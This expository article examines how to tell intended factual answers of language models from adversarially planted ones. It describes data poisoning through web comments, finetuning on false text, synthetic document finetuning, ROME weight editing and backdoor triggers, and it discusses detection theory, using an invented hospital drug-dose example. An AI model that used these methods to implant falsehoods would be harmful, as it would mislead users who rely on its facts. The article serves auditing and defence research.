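# Distinguishing Intended Factual Behaviour from Adversarially Induced Behaviour in Language Models

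## Facts in a language model and the ways they are altered

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model computes the reply "Paris" from billions of numbers that training has adjusted. It has no table of facts that somebody could check. Anyone who can influence the training, or change the numbers afterwards, can change the reply. A wrong answer may therefore be the result of an attack, but untouched models also make plenty of mistakes. Distinguishing intended from adversarially induced factual behaviour means deciding whether a given answer came from the training that the developer authorised or from somebody else's interference.

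The interference considered here changes the model itself. A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood it has just retrieved from the web. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading online sources. Better sources would have fixed that failure, which arose from the choice of sources when the question was asked. A falsehood that entered during training stays in the model whatever text it is given later.

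### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learns these probabilities in stages. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of uncurated text, most of it scraped from the web. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The pre-trained model has broad abilities but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on sample conversations and human preferences. Further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset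 is called finetuning. The weights ordinarily don't change while users chat with the finished model.

Between the question and the answer lie the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular prompt. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, a hidden state, and each of its layers adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

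$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the contribution of a small two-layer network (an MLP) that works on one token at a time. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state.

Meng and colleagues tested which of these activations carry a fact by running prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times: once normally, once with noise added to the subject's name so that "Seattle" became unlikely, and once with the noise still there but a single hidden state restored to its normal value. They counted a state as important if restoring it made "Seattle" likely again. Apart from states just before the answer, the most important were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal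 Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) summarises the account that grew out of such work, in which the model adds attributes to its representation of the subject, carries information about the relation to the end of the prompt, and extracts the matching attribute there.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can record its activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. A probe might separate true statements from false ones, for example. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that uses hidden states and output probabilities to predict whether somebody has altered a fact. A person with only a chat window cannot see the activations and can at best approximate the output probabilities by asking the same question many times.

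### What counts as a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A model that has learned this fact should answer "Paris" to any prompt that contains the subject and expresses the relation, whether the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" or "Which city would you visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" A model that answers "Paris" to only one wording has learned a sentence rather than the fact. From here on, "fact" means a triple whose object the model reliably produces when given the subject and relation, whether or not the triple is true. If a model reliably answers "Rome", then (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) is a fact in that model.

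The strength of a fact is measurable too. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, take a prompt $x$, a correct answer $y^+$ and a false rival $y^-$, and compute

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Rome" 0.03. The difference between their natural log-probabilities is about +3.0. If tampering changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.50, the difference becomes about −2.3. Churina and colleagues call this preference for one answer over the other the model's "belief", and the word need not mean anything more. The difference covers only these two candidates, so it can be positive even when the model writes something other than "Paris".

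A triple can omit context that a fact depends on. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right object without a year, since he played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. Niwa and colleagues add a fourth element, an anchor such as the year. This matters for detecting tampering because an answer that was right some years ago can look like a planted one. Many false claims also contain more than a single triple can express. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts stated that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. The police had reported legal action against 183 people and charges against 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. As Tian and Rizoiu point out, the posts changed both the count and the legal relationship, and a model can retain one of those errors without the other.

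### Four ways to change a fact

**Poisoned pre-training data.** Data poisoning means placing chosen content in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. At the pre-training stage the attacker needs very little access. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider someone who can do no more than post comments on public web pages, with no sight of the developer's code, data or weights. The comment has to land on a page, come through the crawler's text extraction, and then get past the filters that developers use to discard junk. Graf and colleagues estimated each step by simulating it on real crawled pages:

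$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first factor counts every page with detectable comments as open to the attacker, which may be an overestimate. Still, 0.13% of crawled documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open training corpus.

The amount of poisoned training data an attacker needs depends on the goal. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 documents sufficed across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That figure is for planting a hidden behaviour that ordinary text never contradicts, so it is a poor guide to how much poisoned data it takes to change a fact that many clean pages state, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% of all training tokens to try to make models give wrong answers to factual comparisons.

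**Continual pre-training or finetuning on false text.** Developers update finished models by training them on newly collected text, called continual pre-training, and companies finetune models for their own field. An attacker can get false text into the training data or, with more access, run the training themselves. Churina and colleagues observe that filtering pipelines target spam and toxicity. A well-written passage that gives the atomic number of gold as 78 (it is 79) may therefore pass through the filters.

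Further training disturbs a model even when every added sentence is true, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu therefore train a second model on the same rows in the same order, but with true target statements. Such a matched control shows how much of a change comes from the falsehood and how much from the extra training. Researchers can build this control because they know which falsehoods they planted.

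**Synthetic document finetuning (SDF)** trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. It builds a more thorough world around the claim than ordinary finetuning on false text does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then proposes document types and ideas for each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them. The target model trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, it tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a length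 of about 500 tokens per document, which makes about 20 million tokens for one false claim. The procedure varies. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 10,000 documents per claim, including news articles, textbook passages and scripts.

To use SDF, a person needs a second model to write the documents and the ability to train the target model on them. Most published uses are in research and produce an implanted fact, which is a claim put into a model so that others can study it. Developers can also use synthetic documents openly. For example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, train models on synthetic documents about the model's own specification, the written account of how it should behave. Evidence that a model was trained on synthetic documents therefore does not show that it was attacked.

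**Knowledge editing.** Here the attacker skips the documents and changes selected weights directly. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of activations that stands for the subject, averaged over several short texts that end in its name. The method then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the new object likely while leaving the model's other predictions about the subject roughly as they were. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it replaces the matrix with

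$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

where $C$ summarises the keys already in use and the vector $\Lambda$ is set so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The new key now retrieves the new value, with as little disturbance to the other entries as the algebra allows.

Editing a model requires its weights, which anyone can download if the model is openly published. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that editing tools are widely available, need little compute and make changes that are hard to detect, and that anyone can upload an altered model to public repositories without verification. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies text and the developer trains the model, from what they call model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training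 procedure and hands over the finished model.

Each route leaves different material behind:

| Route | Text that caused the change | Earlier version for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | In the developer's corpus, among trillions of tokens | No finished clean version; making one may mean retraining from scratch |
| Continual pre-training or finetuning on false text | In a smaller corpus, held by whoever ran the training | The model from before the update, if someone kept it |
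| Synthetic document finetuning | With whoever generated it | The starting model, if public or kept |
| Knowledge editing | No training corpus | The starting model, if public or kept |

Few people who examine a language model have its weights, its training data and its earlier versions. The developer of a closed model may have all three. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository has the weights and the uploader's account of where they came from. Journalists and most academic auditors of commercial chatbots can only interact with the model through a chat window.

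### Triggers, and facts that need none

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called a trigger, is present in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues planted one that made models produce gibberish whenever a particular string appeared in the user's message. Without the string, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so someone who tests such a model without knowing the string is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

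Planted facts often have no trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe a trigger as a function that modifies the input, for example by adding the letters "cf" to a sentence, but they also allow an identity trigger, which leaves the input unchanged. With an identity trigger, the attacker expects the model to show the planted behaviour to every user who asks the ordinary question. One model that Zhang and colleagues poisoned in this way answered that Texas is smaller than California. Tian and Rizoiu call the general case misinformation without triggers.

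An investigator who suspects the claim about Texas can quickly confirm that the model produces it, and can try a handful of paraphrases to see whether it does so reliably. (An investigator with no suspicion is much worse off, since nobody has a list of everything a model has learned.) Determining whether someone planted the claim is harder. Once a backdoor is found, the investigator can compare the model's two answers to the same question, with and without a meaningless string, and honest training gives no obvious reason for the difference. The claim about Texas offers no such comparison. The model produces it in the same way as any other error, and the wording could as easily come from a carelessly written web page as from a poisoned corpus. A correct reply doesn't rule out tampering either, because Tian and Rizoiu found facts that models gave correctly when asked directly but that still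 pushed decisions towards the planted answer.

### Intended, mistaken or induced

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that police arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. The answer would be an honest error if the developer's crawler had collected Facebook posts making this claim, and nobody had written them to influence a model. It would be induced if someone had spread the same sentences across comment sections so that future models would repeat them. The text could be identical in both cases. A developer might also intend a false answer, for example by teaching a model wrong details about a dangerous subject to keep the right ones from people who would misuse them. Intended factual behaviour covers the answers that the developer meant the model to give, or that its authorised training would have produced. When a model gives a wrong or surprising answer, the question is whether it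 was intended, an honest error, or induced, and how far anyone can tell from the material they hold.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that. Theorists study whether planted and natural content can be told apart at all, and under what assumptions. Measurements of unaltered models show how much of their knowledge researchers can map and how often the models make errors without tampering. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a known falsehood and then look for it in the answers, in the activations, or in the differences between the altered model and its predecessor. Auditors test deployed chatbots, without access to their internals, on claims that propagandists have tried to spread. All of these approaches need a reference standard to compare answers against, and the candidate standards disagree.

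## What an answer could be compared with to call it intended

Suppose a hospital finetunes a language model to answer staff questions about drug doses. The training documents contain the hospital's new dosing guidance, and one of the new doses is false. A pharmacist who later gets a wrong dose from the model wants to know whether anybody meant the model to give it. To find out, she must compare the answer with the truth, the developer's written policy, an earlier version of the model, the answers that authorised training would have produced, or the model's other answers.

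Four of the hospital's drugs, all invented, are enough to show how these candidates disagree:

| Daily dose of | True dose | Model before finetuning | Training documents | Model after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvol | 5 mg | 5 mg | 50 mg (false) | 50 mg |
| Besten | 20 mg (40 mg until this year) | 40 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| Corden | 10 mg | 15 mg | No mention | 15 mg |
| Delvan | 30 mg | A different guess each time | No mention | A different guess each time |

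Arvol has the false dose. Besten's new dose is a legitimate update. The model picked up its error about Corden from careless web pages during pre-training, and it never learned anything about Delvan, which came onto the market later.

The notation that follows is this text's own. Let $P_M(a \mid q)$ be the probability that model $M$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$, with different wordings of the same dose counted as one answer. A reference standard supplies $R(q)$, which assigns each answer the probability $R(a \mid q)$ that it ought to have. The distance between the two is

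$$D(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| P_M(a \mid q) - R(a \mid q) \right|$$

$D(q)$ is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree completely and 1 when they have no answer in common. When a standard permits several answers without ranking them, $R(q)$ is the set of those answers, and $D(q)$ is the total probability the model gives to answers outside it. The model deviates on a question when $D(q)$ exceeds a threshold the investigator chooses, say 0.5.

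### The truth about the world

Under this standard, $R_{\text{truth}}(q)$ contains only the correct answer. Suppose the finetuned model answers the Arvol question with 50 mg in 90% of attempts, 5 mg in 8% and something else in 2%. The distance is then 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, which is a clear deviation. Besten's new dose meets the standard, as long as the pharmacist uses this year's guidance.

Checking an answer against the facts requires knowing the right answer and the date it applies to. *Has this Fact been Edited?* argues for looking for signs of alteration instead, partly because fact-checking is expensive and needs clearly defined targets and specially labelled data. The choice of distance measure also matters. The one used here treats 6 mg and 50 mg as equally wrong answers to the Arvol question, but a pharmacist would want the size of the error to count.

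The truth standard gets Corden wrong. The model's answer of 15 mg is false, so the standard counts it as a deviation, just like the 50 mg answer for Arvol, but nobody tampered with the Corden answer. Every language model gives some false answers, so an investigator who assumed that all false answers were planted would find an attack in every model.

### The developer's written policy

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and it published the current version on 21 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). For a written policy, $R_{\text{policy}}(q)$ is the set of answers that the policy permits.

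OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that OpenAI has reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency. Models should be open about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An older version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more exact about facts. It requires all factual claims about the world to be correct. A model that is not confident enough should look the answer up, hedge, or explain that it cannot answer confidently. OpenAI also ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October 2026 text and the old one "philosophically and practically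 similar", so the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide, although OpenAI has revised the document more than once since.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be truthful, which means sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, with as much confidence as the evidence supports, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

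The two wordings lead to different verdicts on Arvol. Under OpenAI's, an answer of 50 mg breaks the rule because it is incorrect. So does the 15 mg for Corden, and OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of execution errors, in which a model understands the task but gets it wrong. Under Anthropic's truthfulness clause, the planted dose may comply. If finetuning has made the model strongly prefer 50 mg, and "belief" here means only that preference, then the model asserts what it believes. The requirement of well-founded confidence might still rule out the answer, but the pharmacist would need to know what the evidence on Arvol supports to apply it, and then she could check directly whether the answer is true.

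A policy works better than the truth standard for Delvan, because the truth standard accepts only "30 mg", which the model has had no chance to learn. A policy can also accept "I'm not sure, please check the formulary" and reject a confident guess.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its policy, the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe divided the Model Spec into 225 requirements and wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These figures cover every kind of behaviour, from tone to refusals, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, since they did not weight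 the conversations by importance or by how often such requests occur. Even so, each model failed at least a tenth of the conversations although there was no sign of an attacker, so a breach of policy is weak evidence of tampering.

### An earlier trusted version

If the hospital kept a copy $M_0$ of the model from before finetuning, it can use that copy's answers as the reference:

$$R_{\text{earlier}}(a \mid q) = P_{M_0}(a \mid q)$$

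Computing this requires no medical knowledge. The hospital could put thousands of questions to both versions and read only the answers that differ.

Suppose $M_0$ answered 5 mg for Arvol in 90% of attempts, 50 mg in 2% and something else in 8%. The distance after finetuning is 0.88. For Besten, suppose the share of attempts that gave 40 mg fell from 85% to 6% while the share that gave 20 mg rose from 10% to 90%, a distance of 0.80. The two distances are close, even though the hospital finetuned the model specifically to change its answer for Besten. For Corden, the distance is near zero because both versions of the model make the same mistake.

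The comparison works only if $M_0$ can be trusted. If someone had poisoned the pre-training data so that $M_0$ already answered 50 mg for Arvol, the two versions would agree and the comparison would not reveal the poisoning. Even a trustworthy $M_0$ shows the hospital only what the model used to answer, which may not be what anyone intended. For example, nobody at the hospital or the supplier ever intended the 15 mg for Corden.

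### What authorised training would have produced

The fourth reference is a model that may never have existed, one trained by the approved procedure on the approved data and nothing else. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The reference is therefore an average over those choices, written here as $s$:

$$R_{\text{auth}}(a \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[ P_{T(\mathcal{D}_{\text{auth}},\, s)}(a \mid q) \right]$$

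$T$ is the training procedure and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{auth}}$ is the authorised data. Suppose the pharmacists approved a guidance file with 5 mg for Arvol, and somebody changed the dose to 50 mg before training. A model trained on the approved file would answer 5 mg, so the finetuned model deviates from it on Arvol but matches it on the other three drugs. Comparison with a model trained on the approved file is the only standard that separates the tampered dose from all the rest.

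To use this reference, the hospital needs a reliable record of what it approved and the means to train again. It could feasibly repeat finetuning on a small file, but not pre-training. In experiments where researchers planted the falsehood themselves, a matched control approximates this reference.

The record is the harder part for large developers. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough note, sets out three levels of protection. At the highest, a company audits its finished models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps tamper-proof track of all training data. At the lowest, it only runs the audits, and the note's author suspects that frontier companies are now at this level. The note is concerned with models that have hidden loyalties rather than models that give false doses, but reconstructing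 $\mathcal{D}_{\text{auth}}$ requires the same tracking.

Even with a perfect record, the meaning of "authorised" is unclear. If a pharmacist typed 50 instead of 5 and the hospital approved the file, authorised training would produce 50 mg. The distance would be close to zero, and the standard would class the dose as intended, although nobody at the hospital wanted it. Web data raises a similar problem. A developer approves a crawler and filters, not each page, so a false comment that gets through both is authorised in one sense. The developer could define $\mathcal{D}_{\text{auth}}$ to exclude text written to manipulate models, but it would then have to identify the attack before constructing the reference, even though the reference was meant to help find the attack.

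*Has this Fact been Edited?* avoids this with a narrower question. It counts a fact as unedited if the model acquired it in pre-training and as edited if it came from a later editing operation, whether or not the fact is true. The answer helps a developer decide whether to look for unclean training data or an unauthorised change to the weights. It doesn't show whether there was an attack, because a fact from a poisoned pre-training corpus counts as unedited, and Besten's correct new dose would count as edited if the hospital had installed it by knowledge editing.

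### Consistency with the model's other answers

The last standard uses nothing outside the model. The investigator asks $n$ related questions, works out which answer to $q$ each reply implies, and averages:

$$R_{\text{cons}}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(a \mid q)$$

Here $R_i(a \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ implied by the model's replies to the $i$-th related question. If Arvol comes in 5 mg tablets and the model answers that a patient takes one a day, that reply implies 5 mg. Suppose the replies to three of four related questions still imply 5 mg and those to the fourth imply 50 mg. The distance for Arvol is then 0.67, so the false dose deviates. This check requires only chat access to the model. It also partly overlaps with OpenAI's 2025 policy that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

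In the Besten example, the check can mistake a correct update for a planted falsehood. If the hospital's documents stated only the new dose, the model may still advise the old number of tablets. If three of four related answers then point to 40 mg, the distance is 0.69. An attacker can also pass the check with synthetic documents that include patient leaflets, tablet counts and overdose warnings all fitting 50 mg, because the related answers would then agree with the false dose. When two answers conflict, the check doesn't show which one somebody changed.

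### How the five standards class the four doses

| Standard | False dose (Arvol) | Legitimate update (Besten) | Old honest error (Corden) | Never learned (Delvan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Deviates | Matches | Deviates | Deviates, apart from lucky guesses |
| Written policy (OpenAI's 2025 wording) | Deviates | Matches | Deviates | Deviates if it guesses confidently; matches if it admits that it doesn't know |
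| Earlier version | Deviates | Deviates | Matches | Matches, as both versions guess |
| Authorised training | Deviates if someone altered the approved file; matches if the approved file had a typing error | Matches | Matches | Matches, as both models guess |
| Consistency | Deviates if only the dose changed; matches if related answers changed with it | Deviates if only the dose changed; matches if related answers changed with it | Usually matches | No settled answer to compare |

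An ideal standard would have "deviates" in the first column and "matches" in the other three. Authorised training comes closest, but outsiders can compute it least often. Two standards that are easier to apply, truth and the earlier version's answers, can together make many of the same distinctions. If the pharmacist looks only for answers that are false and differ from the earlier version's, Arvol is the only one of the four that remains. She needs the old model, but she has to check the truth only where the two versions disagree.

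This combination finds new falsehoods but misses any that were already in $M_0$. It also picks up accidental damage from the finetuning, such as a falsehood caused by a typing error, so each result is only a suspected attack.

### Most questions have no reference answer

A dose usually depends on the patient. With 1,000 drugs, five age groups, four levels of kidney function and three ways of giving the drug, there are 60,000 dosing questions, not counting rephrasings. The hospital's pharmacists might have reference answers for the 200 they changed.

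Written policies don't fill the gap, because they state how a model should treat facts and rarely what the facts are. The exceptions are illustrative examples, such as OpenAI's use of "Canberra" as the compliant answer to a question about Australia's capital. In another example, the user asks for the population of Paraguay. A model that gives the 2022 census figure from memory violates the policy, since that figure is likely to be out of date, while a compliant model searches the web. The policy prescribes a procedure in this case, and the number depends on what the search finds.

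OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". That target is enough on its own for judging refusals or tone. For a dose of Arvol, the relevant instruction is only to be correct, so a reader still has to find out the correct dose. More reporting by developers would not remove that need. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* asks developers to publish evaluation results for each behaviour in their policies, broken down into parts such as "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". Those results would give the public a compliance rate for honesty, but they would not include the correct dose for the pharmacist to check against.

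The developer or the hospital can write a list of reference answers for the facts that matter most. A hospital could do this for the fifty drugs where a mistake is most likely to be fatal, and test every new version of the model against the list. But an attacker who learned which drugs were on it would target a different one.

The earlier version and the consistency check provide a reference for almost any question, but that reference can be uninformative. For Delvan, $R_{\text{earlier}}$ is a collection of invented numbers, so an investigator can measure the distance from them precisely without learning anything about what the model should answer. The truth is a more authoritative reference, but investigators have it for far fewer questions.

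### Developer, deployer and user

Calling an answer "intended" also requires saying who intended it. A supplier trained the hospital's model, the hospital adapted and deployed it, and clinicians put questions to it. Suppose the hospital deliberately sets Besten at 15 mg rather than the national 20 mg because many of its patients have weak kidneys. The answer "15 mg" is then what the hospital wants, although it differs from what the supplier would call correct. Now suppose a lecturer asks for a prescription with a dangerous mistake for students to find. A reply with 50 mg of Arvol is what this user intends, and both companies' policies allow it. OpenAI exempts situations in which a reasonable user would not expect the truth, and Anthropic calls such statements performative assertions, which do not count as lies.

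The policies differ more on what a deployer may do to a user. In OpenAI's example, a company builds a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and instructs it to say it isn't sure if anyone asks what model it uses. Fred then complies by answering a factual question with "I'm not sure", although this is untrue. Anthropic lets a deployer stop Claude from confirming what it is, but Claude may never directly deny it. Deployers also may not have Claude give false information that could deceive the user.

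In 2025, OpenAI's rules for its models let deployers replace the default objectivity with a chosen viewpoint, and OpenAI acknowledged that the end user might not know. The October 2026 version still permits an explicit request for a particular perspective, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, but the model must not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. OpenAI promises never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Someone who gets a one-sided answer from another company's app can't tell from the answer alone whether that company asked for it. Some developers also intend their own models to give slanted answers.

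Each of these parties therefore has its own $R(q)$, so an investigator has to state whose she is using and, if it comes from a policy, the policy's date. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of how its models behave. When training teaches a model something that contradicts the document, the company may correct the behaviour or revise the document. An answer that violated the policy could therefore comply with a later version, even if the model hasn't changed.

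### False, unintended and adversarial

False, unintended and adversarial answers are easy to confuse. A false answer conflicts with the facts, while an unintended answer conflicts with what the responsible party meant the model to say. An adversarial answer is one that someone without the authority to change the model deliberately caused it to give.

An answer can be false, unintended or adversarially induced without being all three. When a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, OpenAI accepts a reply in which the model claims to know of no such application. That reply is intended, though it may be false. The 15 mg answer for Corden is false and unintended, but no adversary was involved. If a developer had removed dangerous chemistry from a model and an outsider trained it back in, the model's answers about it would be true and would pass a fact-check, but they would be unintended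 and adversarially induced.

Unintended behaviour has many possible causes that don't involve an attacker. OpenAI lists four reasons why its models depart from its policy: training lags behind the latest version of the policy, training accidentally teaches something contrary to it, no training covers every situation, and a model can generalise from its training examples in ways nobody intended. The pharmacist has to rule out these causes for Arvol before she concludes that someone attacked the hospital's model.

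She may not be able to do so from the model. In one version of the story a tired colleague typed 50 for 5, and in the other a saboteur did. If the two files are otherwise identical and the hospital runs the same training with the same random choices, it gets the same weights. The model then gives the same answers to every question with the same probabilities, and every probe gives the same reading. The hospital meant the model to give both the doses in the file and the right doses, because it assumed that these were the same. Only evidence from outside the model, such as the file's edit history or the colleague's memory, can establish which story is true.

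Most attacks do not exactly reproduce an honest mistake. A saboteur who adds thousands of documents or edits the weights directly may leave traces in the model that a typing error would not. An investigator may fail to find these traces for practical reasons, and there is also a proof that, under some assumptions, planted and natural features can be indistinguishable.

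## Theoretical limits on telling planted content from natural content

Theorists have studied whether an investigator who has the training data or the weights could reliably find planted content. Most of this theory covers classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories, and backdoors with triggers, so applying it to facts in a language model takes some inference.

### A planted trigger is one more feature

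*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can alter a small fraction of a classifier's training images. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds a red square to some images and changes their labels to "dog". The trained classifier then labels any photograph with a red square as a dog. Many defences treat the altered images as outliers and try to remove them. Khaddaj and colleagues object that a defender can only recognise outliers by knowing what natural images look like, which nobody has formally described.

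Two examples support the objection. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. In the second example, nobody altered the training data. ImageNet has a category for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into another photograph can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball". By most definitions that is a backdoor, although nobody planted it. These examples are not a proof, but they make it hard to maintain that being planted is a property of the pattern itself.

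Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function $\phi$ that outputs 1 for inputs that have some property and 0 for the rest. "Contains a red square" is a feature, and so is "contains cat ears". The support of a feature in a training set $S$ is the set of examples that have it:

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y) \in S : \phi(x) = 1\}$$

Next they measure how much the model learns from those examples. Let $f(z; S')$ be the output on example $z$ of a model trained on a random subset $S'$ of the data, scored so that higher means a firmer preference for the label that $z$ carries. The output function of the feature is

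$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

In practice, this means training many models on random subsets, keeping those whose subset had exactly $k$ examples with the feature, and averaging their outputs on an example with the feature that they did not train on. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

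$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average output is 0.2 after ten examples and 0.5 after eleven, then $s(10) = 0.3$. A classifier gets much better at recognising a rare dog breed when it sees one more photograph of that breed, but changes very little when it sees one more photograph with grass in it.

Since hats and red squares are both features, a defence needs some further assumption to tell them apart from the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues find four in existing defences, each of which can fail:

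- Altered and clean examples form separate groups in the model's activations. An attacker who knows about the defence can design examples that don't.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as being small. A hat violates this.
- Altered examples do not help the model on clean data. Attacks that leave all labels correct can violate this.
- The natural features that the model needs each appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. In real datasets, many useful features appear in only a few examples.

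Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $p$ be the number of examples with the trigger $\phi_p$. For some fraction $\alpha$ and margin $\delta > 0$, every other feature $\phi$ with the same number of examples must satisfy

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

The argument for this is that an attacker wants the trigger to do nothing without altered examples, so $g(0)$ is low, and to work with all of them, so $g(p)$ is high. The curve must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one instead.

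They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with eight attacks and 100,000 trained models for each. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For seven of the attacks, scoring images by the estimated strength of the trigger gave an AUROC of 0.97 or more. For the eighth, the AUROC was 0.609. That attack altered 5% of the images, and models trained on half the data had already seen so many altered images that more made no difference, so the measured strength was near zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.993.

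Those scores used the true list of altered images. The detection algorithm has no such list, and its AUROC was between 0.744 and 0.955. After it removed the highest-scoring images, retrained classifiers got 83% to 85% of triggered images right in every setting, compared with 11% to 76% before the removal. So detection can work well when its assumption holds.

### From images to facts

Khaddaj and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models, so what follows is an inference from their work. Suppose again that the invented drug Arvol has a true daily dose of 5 mg and a planted one of 50 mg. Let the feature be "this document gives the daily dose of Arvol as 50 mg". Its support is the set of documents that state this, and $g(k)$ is how strongly a model prefers 50 mg after training on $k$ of them.

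Suppose ten forged web pages state a false dose for an obscure drug, Arvol, while ten genuine pages state the correct dose of another obscure drug. The model's confidence in each stated dose starts low and rises as it sees more of the pages. A language model learns an obscure falsehood from a handful of documents in the same way as an obscure truth, so neither the number of supporting pages nor the model's confidence necessarily reveals the forgery. If thousands of genuine pages gave Arvol's dose as 5 mg, however, the forged pages would contradict them, and anyone with the corpus could look for the conflict.

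The strongest-feature assumption also loses much of its justification. A trigger has to override whatever else is in the photograph, but a forged claim that no other page contradicts has nothing to override and need be no stronger than a true one. The attacker's aims are different too. Someone planting a backdoor can use any pattern that works, so removing the strongest one is always worthwhile. Someone who wants a false dose for Arvol needs that particular claim, and the strongest fact with ten supporting documents may well be true. (Training 100,000 large language models to find out is also out of the question.)

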